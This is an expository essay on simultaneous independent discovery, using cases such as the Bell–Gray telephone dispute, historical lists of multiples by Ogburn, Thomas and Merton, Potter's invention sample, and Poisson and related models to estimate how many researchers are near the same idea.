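# Simultaneous independent discovery as evidence of how many researchers are near the same idea

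## What simultaneous discovery is and what it could reveal

Simultaneous independent discovery occurs when two or more people find the same result, or build the same device, without learning of it from each other. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each worked out calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each arrived at natural selection. The idea of multiple discovery has itself been discovered more than once. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Merton (1963) traced its main ingredients back to Francis Bacon and found that historians, inventors, lawyers and Marxists had since announced it anew.

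Most of the debate about simultaneous discoveries has been about whether discoveries depend on great individuals. These cases might also help to estimate how many people are close enough to an idea to find it. If two people reach it in the same month, perhaps twenty others were nearly there, or perhaps those two were the only ones close.

### The telephone as a case

On 14 February 1876, a lawyer for Elisha Gray, an Illinois inventor of telegraph equipment, filed a caveat, or notice of intent to apply for a patent, at the United States Patent Office. It described a device for sending speech over a wire. The same day, a lawyer for Alexander Graham Bell, a professor of elocution in Boston, delivered a full patent application that covered sending vocal sounds. The office suspended Bell's application to give Gray time to complete his own, then lifted the suspension on the disputed ground that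 Bell's papers had arrived two hours before Gray's. It granted Bell the patent on 7 March.

A *multiple* is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently. The telephone is one if Bell and Gray each invented it on their own. The *grade* of a multiple is the number of its independent discoverers. With Bell and Gray, the telephone would be a doublet, of grade two, and a third independent inventor would make it a triplet. Simonton uses the same vocabulary in *Creativity in Science*. A *singleton* is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or team made.

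The qualification about what anyone knows is needed because publication usually ends the search. Once Bell's patent was public, other inventors had little reason to invent the telephone again, and anyone who did would have had trouble proving the idea was their own. Some singletons must therefore be discoveries that would have become multiples if the first announcement had come later, and historians have no direct way to tell how many.

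### The judgements behind a count

Anyone counting multiple discoveries has to decide whether two discoveries are the same, whether they were made independently, and how far apart in time they can be. The telephone is hard to judge on all three criteria.

The more coarsely discoveries are described, the more of them will count as the same. Gray's caveat and Bell's first working instrument both used a liquid transmitter, in which the voice moves a wire in a conducting liquid and so varies the current. In Gray's drawing, both electrodes sit under the surface, nearly touching. In Bell's instrument, one electrode only just touches the liquid, and the resistance changes as it dips deeper. The two designs are the same invention if it is described as "speech carried by a varying current", but different inventions if the description includes where the electrodes are placed.

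Researchers can at least state how alike two papers must be to count as the same discovery. In *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, published in INSEAD Knowledge, the innovation scholar Michaël Bikard describes 10,927 pairs of scientific papers that later authors regularly cite side by side as sharing one discovery. For each pair he gives measures of similarity, such as how often the two are cited together and how similar their wording is, and he lets users set their own threshold for what counts as a twin. Any rate computed from these data therefore depends on the threshold chosen. One of his measures is the number of months between the two publications, which mixes closeness in time with similarity in content. Simonton treats these as separate questions, which seems better for counting, since two papers can be identical and ten years apart.

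*Independence* means that neither finder took the idea, or a decisive part of it, from the other or from someone the other had told. Whether Bell and Gray arrived at the telephone independently has never been quite settled. Electrical inventors formed a small community in which gossip spread fast, and in August 1875 Bell wrote to his backer that it might be unwise to let Gray know anything about the telephone. In 1877 he admitted to Gray that he had known, while Gray's caveat was still confidential, that it concerned a wire vibrating in water. A patent examiner swore in 1886 that he had shown Bell the drawing and taken money from him. But the examiner had sworn the opposite some months before, lawyers for a company that Bell's firm was suing had drawn up the new statement, and Bell denied it under oath. The better evidence for independence predates the dispute. When Gray filed, Bell had been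 experimenting with liquid transmitters for about three years and had held a patent showing several of them for ten months. Few multiples are this well documented, and for most of them the claim of independence rests on the absence of any known contact.

The time window matters as much. The telephone is a doublet if the window is one day, but a window of thirty years also includes Antonio Meucci, whom some accounts credit with a voice apparatus in 1849. Including him raises the grade, provided that his device counts as the same invention, which is the first judgement again. Writers on the subject disagree about the window. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) reserves the term for discoveries that are both independent and simultaneous, whereas Merton also includes rediscoveries made years later by someone unaware of the first.

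How close in time discoveries must be to count as simultaneous depends on the question being asked. Gregor Mendel presented his results on heredity in 1865, and Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak rediscovered them in 1900. All four men are relevant to whether the laws of heredity would have been found without Mendel. The three discoveries in 1900 suggest that several people were close to the idea at that time, but the thirty-five-year gap before them suggests that Mendel may have had no close rival in 1865.

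### The time was ripe, great minds converge, or many people tried

Sociologists have mostly favoured the zeitgeist explanation, that multiples occur because the time is ripe. In Merton's version, a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. If so, any competent person at the frontier could make the discovery, the early death of one of them would change little, and multiples should be the normal case. In 1961 Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples; the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him as calling singletons "the residual cases, requiring special explanation". Two years later he wrote more cautiously that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had yet properly identified.

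The rival view is that only a few exceptional minds can make a major discovery, and that a multiple arises when two of them turn to the same problem. Multiples should then be rare and involve few discoverers, and famous scientists should be over-represented among those discoverers and tend to be first. Henry Cavendish is a standard counterexample. He left many discoveries unpublished, and other people made them again after his death. According to the University of Turku's account, this proves that no individual mind can explain a discovery. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the case shows that Cavendish was not the only person able to make those discoveries, but not how many others could have.

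Merton's compromise was to argue that other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many lesser scientists, each contributing a part. On this view, one outstanding researcher does the work of many ordinary ones, so a count of the people near an idea will mislead unless it weights them by ability.

Multiples can also be read as mere coincidences. When many people make many attempts, each with a small chance of success, two will occasionally succeed at the same thing. If so, doublets should outnumber triplets, and triplets quadruplets, in proportions that the Poisson formula gives from a single average. Many ideas should also go undiscovered, and the people who appear in multiples should mostly be those who make the most attempts. This reading does not imply that multiples are either common or rare.

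In *Abstracts 1-199*, the psychologist Simonton summarises his test of the three readings, published in 1979. Using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he examined how the grades were distributed and whether eminent people took part in more multiples and won priority more often. Chance did best and the zeitgeist came second. He went on to combine features of all three readings in one probabilistic account. This seems right, because the readings describe different parts of one process. The state of knowledge sets how hard the idea is to find, talent makes some people more likely to find it than others, and luck determines who does.

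### Crowding and expected finders

*Crowding* is the number of searchers who have a real chance of finding a given idea in a given period. It is the quantity of interest, but nobody observes it directly. Merton pointed out that historians usually know which scientists made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed.

The successes can help to estimate the number of *expected finders*, λ (lambda), which is the average number of independent finders per idea. When all searchers are equally able, λ equals the number of searchers times each one's chance of success. For example, if 100 people are searching where an idea lies and each has a 1% chance of finding it within the year, then λ = 100 × 0.01 = 1.

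When ideas average one finder each and searchers succeed or fail independently, about 37 of every 100 ideas go unfound, 37 get a single finder and 26 get two or more. So roughly four in ten of the ideas that anyone finds are multiples, even though no searcher had more than a 1% chance of finding any given idea. Where abilities differ, λ is the sum of everybody's chances, so a person with a 10% chance adds as much to λ as ten people with a 1% chance each, which is Merton's point about genius in numerical form.

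Merton had a practical reason for caring about the missing number. Funding bodies of his day worried about wasteful duplication, and the obvious remedy was to give one grant per problem. In the example above, cutting the number of searchers from 100 to 10 lowers the chance that anyone finds the idea from about 63% to under 10%. Raising it to 300 increases the chance to about 95%, but about 80% of ideas then have two or more finders. Merton accepted that duplicate work may well be wasteful on routine problems, but argued that it may not be wasteful at all on basic ones. To choose a sensible amount of duplication, a funder would have to know how many searchers a problem needs, and of what ability.

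### What else could produce a high rate

The *rediscovery rate* is the share of discoveries that someone else also makes independently within a stated period. A high rate may mean that many researchers are close to each idea, but it can also have several other causes.

The ideas may simply be easy to find. Ten searchers who each have a 10% chance of success also give λ = 1, and they produce almost the same share of multiples as the hundred searchers did. The rate of multiples therefore cannot distinguish a large crowd from a small crowd with an easy task without outside information on how many people were searching or how hard the search was.

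Another possibility is *common exposure*, in which searchers get the same information or tools and so look in the same place at the same time. *Progression of the Inevitable* recounts that Darwin and Wallace both reached natural selection after reading the same book on population, by Thomas Malthus. Neither copied the other, so their finds were independent in the sense defined above, but they shared an influence. Merton thought that researchers far apart ordinarily respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. Such shared influences violate the assumption that searchers succeed or fail separately, and can concentrate finds on a few ideas even when the number of searchers hasn't grown. Evidence from periods when a new tool spread, or when communication between groups stopped, bears on the size of this effect.

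Leaks also raise the apparent rate of simultaneous discovery. If Bell had really taken the liquid transmitter from Gray's caveat, the telephone would look like a doublet even though that part was discovered only once. Loose definitions of sameness raise the rate too, because more inventions count as the same under "speech by varying current" than under "a wire dipping into liquid".

Other errors make multiples look rarer than they are. Simonton concluded that the number on record may fall well short of the true number, especially for multiples with few discoverers, and early publication hides others. Bikard notes that several teams can share the credit for a scientific discovery, while the patent system gives the whole reward to one team, so duplicates are easier to miss among inventions than among scientific papers. A low recorded rate therefore doesn't prove that each researcher is alone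 in pursuing an idea.

The best-known evidence of simultaneous discovery is a list of nearly 150 multiples that the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled in 1922, and later lists are longer. Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that all these lists show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens, because no compiler set out to survey ideas in general, including those that only one person had. The lists probably also favour famous discoveries, because scholars have searched their histories for rival claimants. Clancy reads the wider research as showing that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that everyone expects to be big and much less common for the rest.

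## Historical lists of multiple discoveries

### The list of 1922

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, took their 148 cases from published histories of the sciences and of practical invention. Nearly all date from the last few centuries, for which written records are fuller. Ogburn and Thomas followed the general practice where the histories disagreed about who had done what. They left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino's contribution in 1571 and William Harvey's in 1616 seemed too different, and they kept some doubtful names with question marks beside them.

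Roughly 90 of the entries name two finders, about 35 name three, and the remaining two dozen or so name four or more, up to nine claimants for the telescope. Ogburn and Thomas set no limit on how far apart in time the finders could be. In about forty entries, all the dated finders share the same year, but more than twenty entries span at least two decades, and the entry for the principle of hydrostatics pairs Archimedes with Simon Stevin, who came more than eighteen centuries later. As with Mendel, a gap that long is no evidence that the first finder had close rivals.

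Compiling the list from other people's histories also introduced mistakes. The entry on respiration lists five men, all dated 1777, including Davy, but Humphry Davy was born in 1778. The entry for the incandescent light lists two early claimants, Starr and Jobard, but omits Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Such mistakes do not undermine the claim that multiple discoveries happen, but they matter more for later work that fitted probability distributions to counts from such lists.

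### Why inventions might be inevitable

Ogburn and Thomas concluded from the list that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, although nobody can know beforehand what it will be.

Any large population contains a few very able people, and Ogburn thought their share could stay about the same over a long period. But the stock of existing things they can combine grows. The makers of the telegraph already had electricity, coils, batteries and circuits, and most of the novelty lay in combining these to send messages. Likewise, once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to put an engine in a boat.

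In this argument, demand makes people try harder but can't supply the parts an invention needs. People wanted faster transport and cures for their children's diseases for thousands of years without getting either, because the necessary parts did not exist. Ogburn therefore called the proverb that necessity is the mother of invention a half truth, and preferred to say that "the existing culture is the mother of inventions".

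The wheel was harder for him to explain. He believed that people had probably invented it only once, although rolling logs and draught animals must have been common in many places. He answered that a fuller account of the conditions would explain the exception, and that in our ignorance we call the unexplained part chance. But that answer would fit any invention, because however many peoples invented it, one could say that conditions were ripe in exactly those places.

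Ogburn also considered listing inventions that had occurred only once, but thought the list would be "of little significance", since nobody has a reason to reinvent something already widely known. He was right about the reason, but the list is still needed to estimate how often ideas have more than one finder. If the same histories hold 150 singletons beside the 148 multiples, about half of all ideas had a second finder, but if they hold 15,000, about 1% did. The 148 cases are compatible with both, which supports Clancy's objection to such lists. The popular inference that someone else would have come up with relativity if Einstein had died in childhood requires the number of singletons, which nobody collected.

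### Singletons as forestalled multiples

Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, argued that many apparent singletons are *forestalled multiples*, in which other researchers were pursuing the same discovery but stopped when someone else published it. He collected more cases than the 1922 list (later writers give the total as 261 or 264), but his argument rests less on that number than on these abandoned searches.

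Merton could not observe the people who stopped, so he looked for signs that scientists expect to be beaten. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments. Scientists keep early work secret and rush out papers to establish priority. In a sample of eminent American scientists, rivalry ranked second to curiosity as a motive for work. An American clearing house for biologists existed partly to spare them the distress of finishing a manuscript and then learning that someone else had done the same research. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud was interested in priority, although his biographer Ernest Jones wrote that he never was.

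One of Freud's near misses shows how a forestalled multiple might come about. In 1884 he was studying the medical uses of cocaine, and wrote to his fiancée that any number of other people might already be experimenting with it. He suggested that his friend Königstein, an eye specialist, test the drug on eye diseases, and then interrupted his work to visit her. By the time Freud came back, another friend, Carl Koller, had done the decisive experiments. Koller became the recognised discoverer of local anaesthesia, though Königstein claimed a share of the credit.

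So at least three people were close to a discovery usually credited to one. But they were not independent, because Freud had talked about cocaine to both of the others, and those conversations may largely explain why several people were close at once. The example supports Merton's view that the published record leaves out people who came close to a discovery, but it also suggests that some of them got the idea from the same person.

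The wider evidence about priority is weaker than it looks. Scientists who worry about being beaten believe they have rivals, but they may be wrong about how many. In a profession that gives nearly all the credit to whoever is first, people would be secretive and rush their work even if simultaneous discoveries were uncommon, much as people insure their houses against fires that few will have.

Merton's claim that all discoveries are multiples "in principle" also cannot be tested as stated, because a discovery with two finders confirms it and one with a single finder can always be put down to forestalling. He did not specify what proportion of singletons would have had a second finder, or within what period, if the first had kept quiet. A testable version would say, for example, that half would have had one within ten years.

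Discoveries that stayed hidden come closest to providing a direct test, and Merton used Henry Cavendish's unpublished work this way. This sample is probably biased too. Historians often recognise an old notebook entry as a discovery because somebody later published the same thing, so they can easily overlook hidden results that nobody repeated.

Confirming that a discovery was made independently more than once does not explain why its discoverers reached the same idea. Jacobus van 't Hoff and Joseph Le Bel both proposed in 1874 that the carbon atom's bonds point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Brooke notes that one philosopher treats this as a case of evidence building up until the conclusion became irresistible. Others explain such coincidences by social and economic conditions, pointing out, for example, that Darwin and Wallace both grew up amid industrial competition. The two explanations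 imply different numbers of researchers near the idea. If the evidence forces the conclusion, anyone who knows the evidence could make the discovery, but if a particular social experience is also needed, many well-informed specialists may not be able to.

### A place for genius

Garfield (2004), in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, recalls Merton's view that a genius does the work of many lesser scientists. On this view, a great scientist should have taken part in many multiples, and Merton cited the number involving undoubted geniuses as part of his evidence. Garfield also recalls that a magazine version of Merton's argument opened with a narrower suggestion, that great scientists might seem unnecessary because ordinary ones keep duplicating their discoveries.

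The 1922 list fits this quite well. Galileo appears in seven of its entries, the English physicist Charles Wheatstone in six and Newton in five. About twenty other people share Galileo's seven entries, but four of them would have been enough to replace him, because some appear more than once. Cornelis Drebbel is a claimant for the telescope, the microscope and the thermometer, Christiaan Huygens for the pendulum clock and the law of inertia, and Marci for the law of impact. Any one of the three other observers of sunspots would have covered the remaining entry. This count accepts several attributions that Ogburn and Thomas marked as disputed.

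Prolific people would appear often in any list of discoveries, even if their discoveries were no more likely than others to be made independently by someone else. Historians have also searched hardest for rival claimants to the discoveries of famous people. To separate these effects from Merton's, we would need to know how many of Galileo's discoveries had no other claimant, and a list of multiples omits those.

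### Were they the same discovery?

In 1966 the economist Jacob Schmookler criticized the lists on other grounds, doubting that many supposed multiples were the same discovery. Edward Constant and Don Patinkin later took up this criticism.

Ogburn and Thomas said their most serious difficulty was that one discoverer's contribution was often more complete than another's. They gave the example of the nebular hypothesis, the idea that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, which Laplace worked out in more scientific detail than Kant. Their entry for the periodic law shows how much the description of a discovery can change the count. The entry credits De Chancourtois, Newlands and Lothar Meyer with arranging the elements in an ascending series in 1864, and Meyer and Mendeleev with stating the law of periodicity in 1869. Someone who treats all of this as one discovery counts four discoverers.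 Someone who separates the steps counts a triplet and a doublet, and someone who insists on Mendeleev's exact table counts a singleton.

The best reply is that discoveries don't have to be identical to answer the question most of these writers were asking. Meyer's version of the periodic table, for example, is close enough to Mendeleev's for judging whether chemistry would have had one without him. The legal scholar Mark Lemley similarly argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that separate inventors reach almost every significant technology at nearly the same time.

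This reply works less well when the question is how many researchers are near the same idea. Two people with different solutions to one problem are both near the problem, but each may be the only person near their own solution. A count based on broad descriptions therefore overstates how many people were near a particular idea, because it measures how many were working on the problem.

Independence is just as hard to establish from a list. Ogburn thought that peoples borrow far more of their technology than they invent, which is a reason to doubt duplicates between people who could have heard of each other. The 1922 list includes several cases in which one claimant, or his followers, had questioned whether the other worked independently. The safest examples are those in which the later finder plainly did not know of the earlier work, and these tend to have long gaps between the two discoveries.

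### A sample with a denominator

For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, started with Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and kept about 190 from between 1800 and 1970. He searched the historical literature for other inventors of each one and sorted what he found into three categories.

The weakest kind of parallel is a description of the same basic idea with a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a transistor-like device qualifies, although he probably never built one and almost certainly couldn't have made it work with the materials of the time. A stronger kind is a serious attempt that failed. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, which was the right approach, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch got it to work. The strongest kind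 is a success or near-success, such as the jet engines of Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain.

Of the 190 inventions, 105 (55%) had a parallel effort of at least one of these kinds, and 72 (38%) had a parallel success or near-success. For the remaining 33 of the 105, Potter found only rivals who had described the idea or tried and failed.

Potter excluded apparent duplicates that were really copies. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock seems to have started only after studying a sample of Goodyear's product. Other cases required judgement. Potter generally accepted a historian's statement that two efforts were independent, and he didn't rule out inventors merely because they might have known of each other. This probably makes his rates somewhat too high.

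The rate showed no clear trend over the 170 years. Parallel successes may have become less common in the twentieth century, but the sample is too small to tell. With an average of about 11 inventions per decade, chance alone would often move a decade's figure by 15 percentage points in either direction, even if the underlying rate stayed at 38%. Potter also compared electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic, medical and other inventions, and found no more variation between them than he would expect from samples of that size.

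Potter's rates are much higher than those Clancy collected for ordinary papers and patents. Potter suspects this is because he chose famous inventions, many of which solved problems that people already knew were important. Many inventors worked on preventing steel from rusting and lamps from setting fire to mines, for example, and they all had the same materials available. Other inventions on the timeline, such as electrical induction, became important only later. Potter takes the high overall rate as weak evidence that more than one person independently discovers ideas like these too, but he says a proper test would have to calculate their rate separately.

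A discovery may also be more likely to become famous because it was made several times. Merton argued that scientists often overlook a published discovery and are more likely to notice a repeated one. Suppose that half of all announcements go unnoticed. A singleton then has a 50% chance of being remembered, and a doublet 75%. If 30% of all inventions were doublets and the rest singletons, doublets would make up 39% of the remembered ones, close to Potter's figure for parallel successes. The opposite error also occurs, because failed attempts leave few records, so some of the 85 inventions without a known rival must have had one.

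The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) summed up the article by describing heroic inventors as the winners of close races, which some of them were. By Potter's dates, von Ohain's engine first ran in 1938 and Whittle's in 1939. But Potter set no time limit, so a parallel effort in his sample need not mean that two people were close to the idea at once. Lilienfeld, for example, was 22 years ahead of the Bell Labs team that built the transistor.

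Potter's method includes people who tried and failed, whom most lists omit, and this is its most useful feature for estimating crowding. However, it records only whether an invention had any rival, not how many. Inventors in England and Scotland made at least thirty attempts to build a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, and seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. In the total of 105, each of these inventions counts the same as one with a single rival.

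## The chance model of Price and Simonton

The historical lists give the number of doublets, triplets and higher grades but omit singletons, so they do not show what share of ideas had more than one finder. If the numbers follow a known curve, one can extend it to estimate how many ideas had a single finder and how many had none. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested such a curve in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*.

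### Apples and pickers

Price pictured scientists as people reaching blindly for apples on a tree. Some apples are grabbed by one person, some by several, and some by no one.

Suppose 1,000 pickers each reach once, at random, for one of 1,000 apples. Each picker has a 0.999 chance of missing a given apple, so the chance that all 1,000 miss it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%.

More generally, if N searchers each have a chance p of finding an idea, the probability that exactly k of them find it is

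P(k) = [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

The part in square brackets is the number of ways to choose the k successful searchers. The next part is the chance that those k all succeed, and the last is the chance that everyone else fails. When N is large and p is small, the bracket is close to N^k / k! and the last part is close to e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718. Writing λ for Np then gives the Poisson formula:

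P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The number of searchers and each searcher's chance of finding the idea now appear only as a product, λ. The table shows the percentage of ideas with each number of finders for several values of λ.

| Expected finders (λ) | Nobody | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 8% | 1% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 18% | 8% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 27% | 32% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 22% | 58% |

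In the orchard, λ is 1. About 368 apples have no picker, 368 have one, 184 have two and 80 have three or more.

The Poisson approximation is accurate only when each searcher's chance of success is small. Simonton recounts an informal experiment in which it was large. On eight occasions, the psychologist Herbert Simon told a colleague over lunch that he had data following an exponential curve at large values and a straight line at small ones, and asked for a smooth function to fit both. Five of the eight, all good applied mathematicians, arrived within minutes at the formula for black-body radiation that won Max Planck a Nobel Prize. If each had a five in eight chance, the probability that all eight would fail was about 0.04%, whereas the Poisson formula with λ = 5 gives 0.7%. The experiment also shows how much p depends on where the search begins. Simon had already reduced a problem in physics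 to a puzzle about curves, so his colleagues' success doesn't show that they were close to posing Planck's question themselves.

"Chance" in this model means the probability that a researcher makes a discovery, whether by accident or by careful reasoning. Simonton's book lists many famous accidents, including the discoveries of X-rays, radioactivity and penicillin, but the Poisson formula does not require them. If 100 chemists each reason carefully towards an answer and each has a 1% chance of reaching it, doublets and triplets will occur in the same proportions as if each had a 1% chance of stumbling on it. So a good fit to the formula is not evidence that discoveries happen by accident.

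### Estimating the missing discoveries

Dividing the formula for one grade by the formula for the grade below it gives

P(k + 1) / P(k) = λ / (k + 1)

The ratio of triplets to doublets should be λ/3, so one can estimate λ from a list that contains no singletons. The number of singletons should then be the number of doublets times 2/λ, and the number of ideas that nobody found should be the number of singletons divided by λ.

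Ogburn and Thomas's 1922 list of 148 multiples has roughly 90 doublets, 35 triplets and 23 entries of higher grade. The ratio of triplets to doublets gives λ = 3 × 35/90, or about 1.17. The formula then implies about 154 singletons and 132 ideas that nobody found. Both figures are extrapolations that depend on the assumption that the same curve holds for grades one and zero.

With λ = 1.17, there should be about 13 discoveries in the higher grades, but the list has about 23. This is a sign of *overdispersion*, meaning that the counts vary more from idea to idea than a single λ allows. The telescope, with nine claimants, is an extreme case.

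Fitting a single λ to all three groups gives a value of about 1.45. The expected numbers are then 86 doublets, 41 triplets and 21 higher grades, which are fairly close to the actual counts. Random variation would produce a mismatch at least this large about one time in five, so the list by itself doesn't rule out the simple model. But using the whole list instead of two of its three groups lowers the estimated number of ideas that nobody found from 132 to 82. At this λ, the chance that any idea in the set would have nine or more finders is also below 1%, so the telescope is hard to explain unless it was unusually easy to invent or some of its claimants weren't independent inventors.

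### The studies of 1978 and 1979

In a 1978 paper, which he summarises in *Select Publication Abstracts*, Simonton fitted the Poisson distribution to this list and to Merton's larger one. He found that it predicted almost all of the variation in the number of multiples of each grade. He concluded that many multiples were probably missing from the record, especially those with few discoverers, and that a large proportion of possible discoveries must never have been made. He also concluded that luck played so large a part that the great-genius theory was no more tenable than the theory that social conditions determine discoveries.

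Records that omit more doublets than triplets make discovery look more certain than it was. If historians recorded only half of the doublets that belonged on the 1922 list, but all of the triplets, the true number of doublets would be 180 and λ would fall from 1.17 to 0.58. The share of ideas that nobody found would rise from 31% to 56%.

In the 1979 study, Simonton found more support for chance than for ripe conditions or genius. He used four tests, two on the distribution of grades and two on the discoverers.

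One test examined the distribution of grades across all the multiples, and another examined it within each discipline. The disciplines need separate treatment because they may have different values of λ. If ideas average two finders in one field and half a finder in another, the pooled data will have too many high grades to fit any single Poisson curve, even when each field follows its own curve exactly. A pooled sample could also appear to fit well even though the fields differ.

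Another test was whether eminent scientists took part in more multiples. If ripe conditions alone explained discovery, it should matter little who the discoverer was. But finding that eminent scientists did take part in more would not distinguish well between genius and chance, since they also tend to make more attempts.

The remaining test was whether the more eminent discoverers tended to be first. This is closer to a direct test of genius, since a genius should reach the answer before an ordinary researcher. But being first also brings fame. Bell is more famous than Gray largely because he got the telephone patent, so eminence and priority would be somewhat associated even if chance decided who came first.

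### Would every discovery have been made anyway?

The grades of multiples are an argument against inevitability. If an idea has a 95% chance of being found, λ must be about 3, because e^(−3) is about 5%. But when λ is 3, triplets are as common as doublets. Raising the chance to 99% requires a λ of about 4.6, and then quadruplets outnumber both. On the 1922 list, doublets outnumber triplets by more than two to one. If all ideas had the same λ, it would have to be close to 1, and about a third of the ideas within reach would go unfound.

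Such estimates bear on Merton's question of how much duplicated research is worth paying for. Under the Poisson model, each additional expected finder cuts the number of missed ideas by 63%. Raising λ from 1 to 2 leads to the discovery of about 23 more ideas in every 100, raising it from 2 to 3 adds another 9, and raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 3. A funder would need to know the current λ to weigh those gains against the cost of the extra researchers, and no one knows it.

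However, the argument against inevitability assumes that people get only one chance to find each idea. An apple that everybody misses is still on the tree the next year. Suppose λ is 1 every year and searchers keep looking for each idea until the end of the year in which somebody finds it. Then 37% of the ideas remain unfound after one year, 14% after two, and under 1% after five.

In this example, the distribution of grades is the same every year. About 58% of the ideas found have one finder, 29% have two and 13% have three or more, so the ratio of doublets to triplets is constant. A historian with only the list of multiples could not tell whether searchers had tried for one year and missed a third of the ideas or tried for five years and missed almost none.

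So the fit supports the claim that an idea may well go unfound in any particular period even when several people could find it. It does not support the stronger claim that much of science and technology might never have come about. Merton's conclusion that other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries is compatible with this. In *Creativity in Science*, Simonton calls the chance view "strikingly incompatible" with the zeitgeist view, but the two are compatible because repeated tries can make a discovery close to certain even when its date and discoverer are matters of luck.

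### When searchers hear of each other

In the simple model, one person's success has no effect on anyone else's, but real scientists read about each other's discoveries in journals. In 1983 the sociologists Brannigan and Wanner proposed a rival model and tested a theory of multiples based on communication. If people stop looking for something once they hear that somebody has found it, each discovery makes another one less likely, an effect statisticians call negative contagion. High grades are then rarer than they would be under a Poisson distribution with the same number of would-be finders.

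A model without communication leaves out something important, because most scientists since the seventeenth century have had some way to hear of a rival's success. There are exceptions. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2017) describes how the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in formulas for sums of powers, appeared in posthumous works by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. News of a result can also fail to reach other researchers long after publication. Johannes Kepler classified the semiregular tilings of the plane (regular polygons arranged in the same way around every corner) in 1619, and at least three other people classified them again, in 1887, 1905 and 1907.

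Adding communication to the model can greatly change the estimate of missed ideas without much changing the distribution of grades. Suppose that an average of three researchers would find each idea, but that once one announces it, each of the others has a 55% chance of hearing about it in time to stop. Every 148 multiples would then include about 84 doublets, 43 triplets and 21 higher grades. The simple model with λ = 1.45 gives almost the same numbers: 86, 41 and 21. But it implies about 82 missed ideas, compared with only 13 in the model with communication.

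Singletons also differ between the two models. Without communication, each singleton is an idea that only one person would have found in the period. With communication, about 60 of the roughly 99 singletons are what Merton called forestalled multiples, ideas that at least one other person would have found but stopped pursuing after hearing of the discovery. The counts are therefore as consistent with Merton's view that many apparent singletons are forestalled multiples as they are with there being none.

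Simonton (1986) responded by analyzing the Brannigan–Wanner model in *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance*. In the same year he also ran six computer simulations, which started from the same random mechanism and added complications, including exhaustion, communication about successes and failures, and differences in the probability of success. All six produced the same distribution of grades but different numbers of nulltons, his term for ideas that nobody found.

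This is a good defence of the Poisson curve, because the curve can still hold under realistic changes to the assumptions. But it weakens the 1978 conclusion that many possible discoveries must have been total failures. If models with many nulltons and models with few produce the same grades, we can't infer the number of nulltons from a good fit to the grades.

### When some ideas are easier than others

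The apple picture also treats all ideas as equally easy to find, although some are much easier than others, and an idea can suddenly become easier. Whitty suggests that some simultaneous discoveries in mathematics follow an "unlocking idea" that puts several results within reach. Around 2003, three mathematical proofs of the same theorem about Moufang loops, a type of algebraic structure, appeared independently, and all three relied on a 70-page classification that Peter Kleidman had published in 1987. In 2013, Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made independent advances on the gaps between prime numbers, following a breakthrough by three other mathematicians in 2005.

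An unlocking idea can produce many multiples without more searchers. Suppose that half of all ideas are locked, so that nobody can find them yet, and the other half have two expected finders each. The average over all ideas is still one, but about 69% of the ideas that somebody finds are multiples, compared with 42% when every idea has a λ of 1. Someone who estimated λ from the multiples alone would get 2, which describes only the unlocked ideas.

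The timing of discoveries can show whether an explanation of this kind is complete. Whitty regards the two proofs of the prime number theorem in 1896 as inevitable once Bernhard Riemann laid out a plan of attack in 1859. If Riemann's plan had been the only thing needed, mathematicians would have had a fairly steady chance of completing the proof in each of the next 37 years. At a rate of about one proof every 37 years, the chance of a second independent proof within a year of the first is about 3%. More likely, some further advance made the proof much easier shortly before 1896, or more people took up the problem.

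Ideas may also vary in difficulty more gradually. Suppose that λ follows an exponential distribution across ideas, so that most ideas have a low λ and a few have a high one. The number of finders then follows a geometric distribution, in which the number of discoveries at each grade is a fixed fraction of the number at the grade below. The fraction that best fits the 1922 list is about 39%, which corresponds to a mean λ of 0.65. The next table compares this model with the two described earlier, using parameters chosen to bring each model close to the numbers on the list.

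| | Doublets | Triplets | Higher grades | Singletons | Found by nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1922 list | 90 | 35 | 23 | not listed | not listed |
| Same λ for every idea (1.45) | 86 | 41 | 21 | 118 | 82 |
| λ = 3, and news stops 55% of later finders | 84 | 43 | 21 | 99 | 13 |
| λ varies, with a mean of 0.65 | 90 | 35 | 23 | 228 | 581 |

The model in which λ varies fits best, but all three models account for at least 96% of the variation in the numbers of doublets, triplets and higher grades. Any curve that falls steeply and then levels off will fit closely. Simonton's finding that the Poisson distribution explains almost all of the variation is therefore weaker evidence for that distribution than it seems. Other models can fit as well and still give very different estimates for the ideas that are not on the list. Here the estimated number of ideas that nobody found ranges from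 13 to 581.

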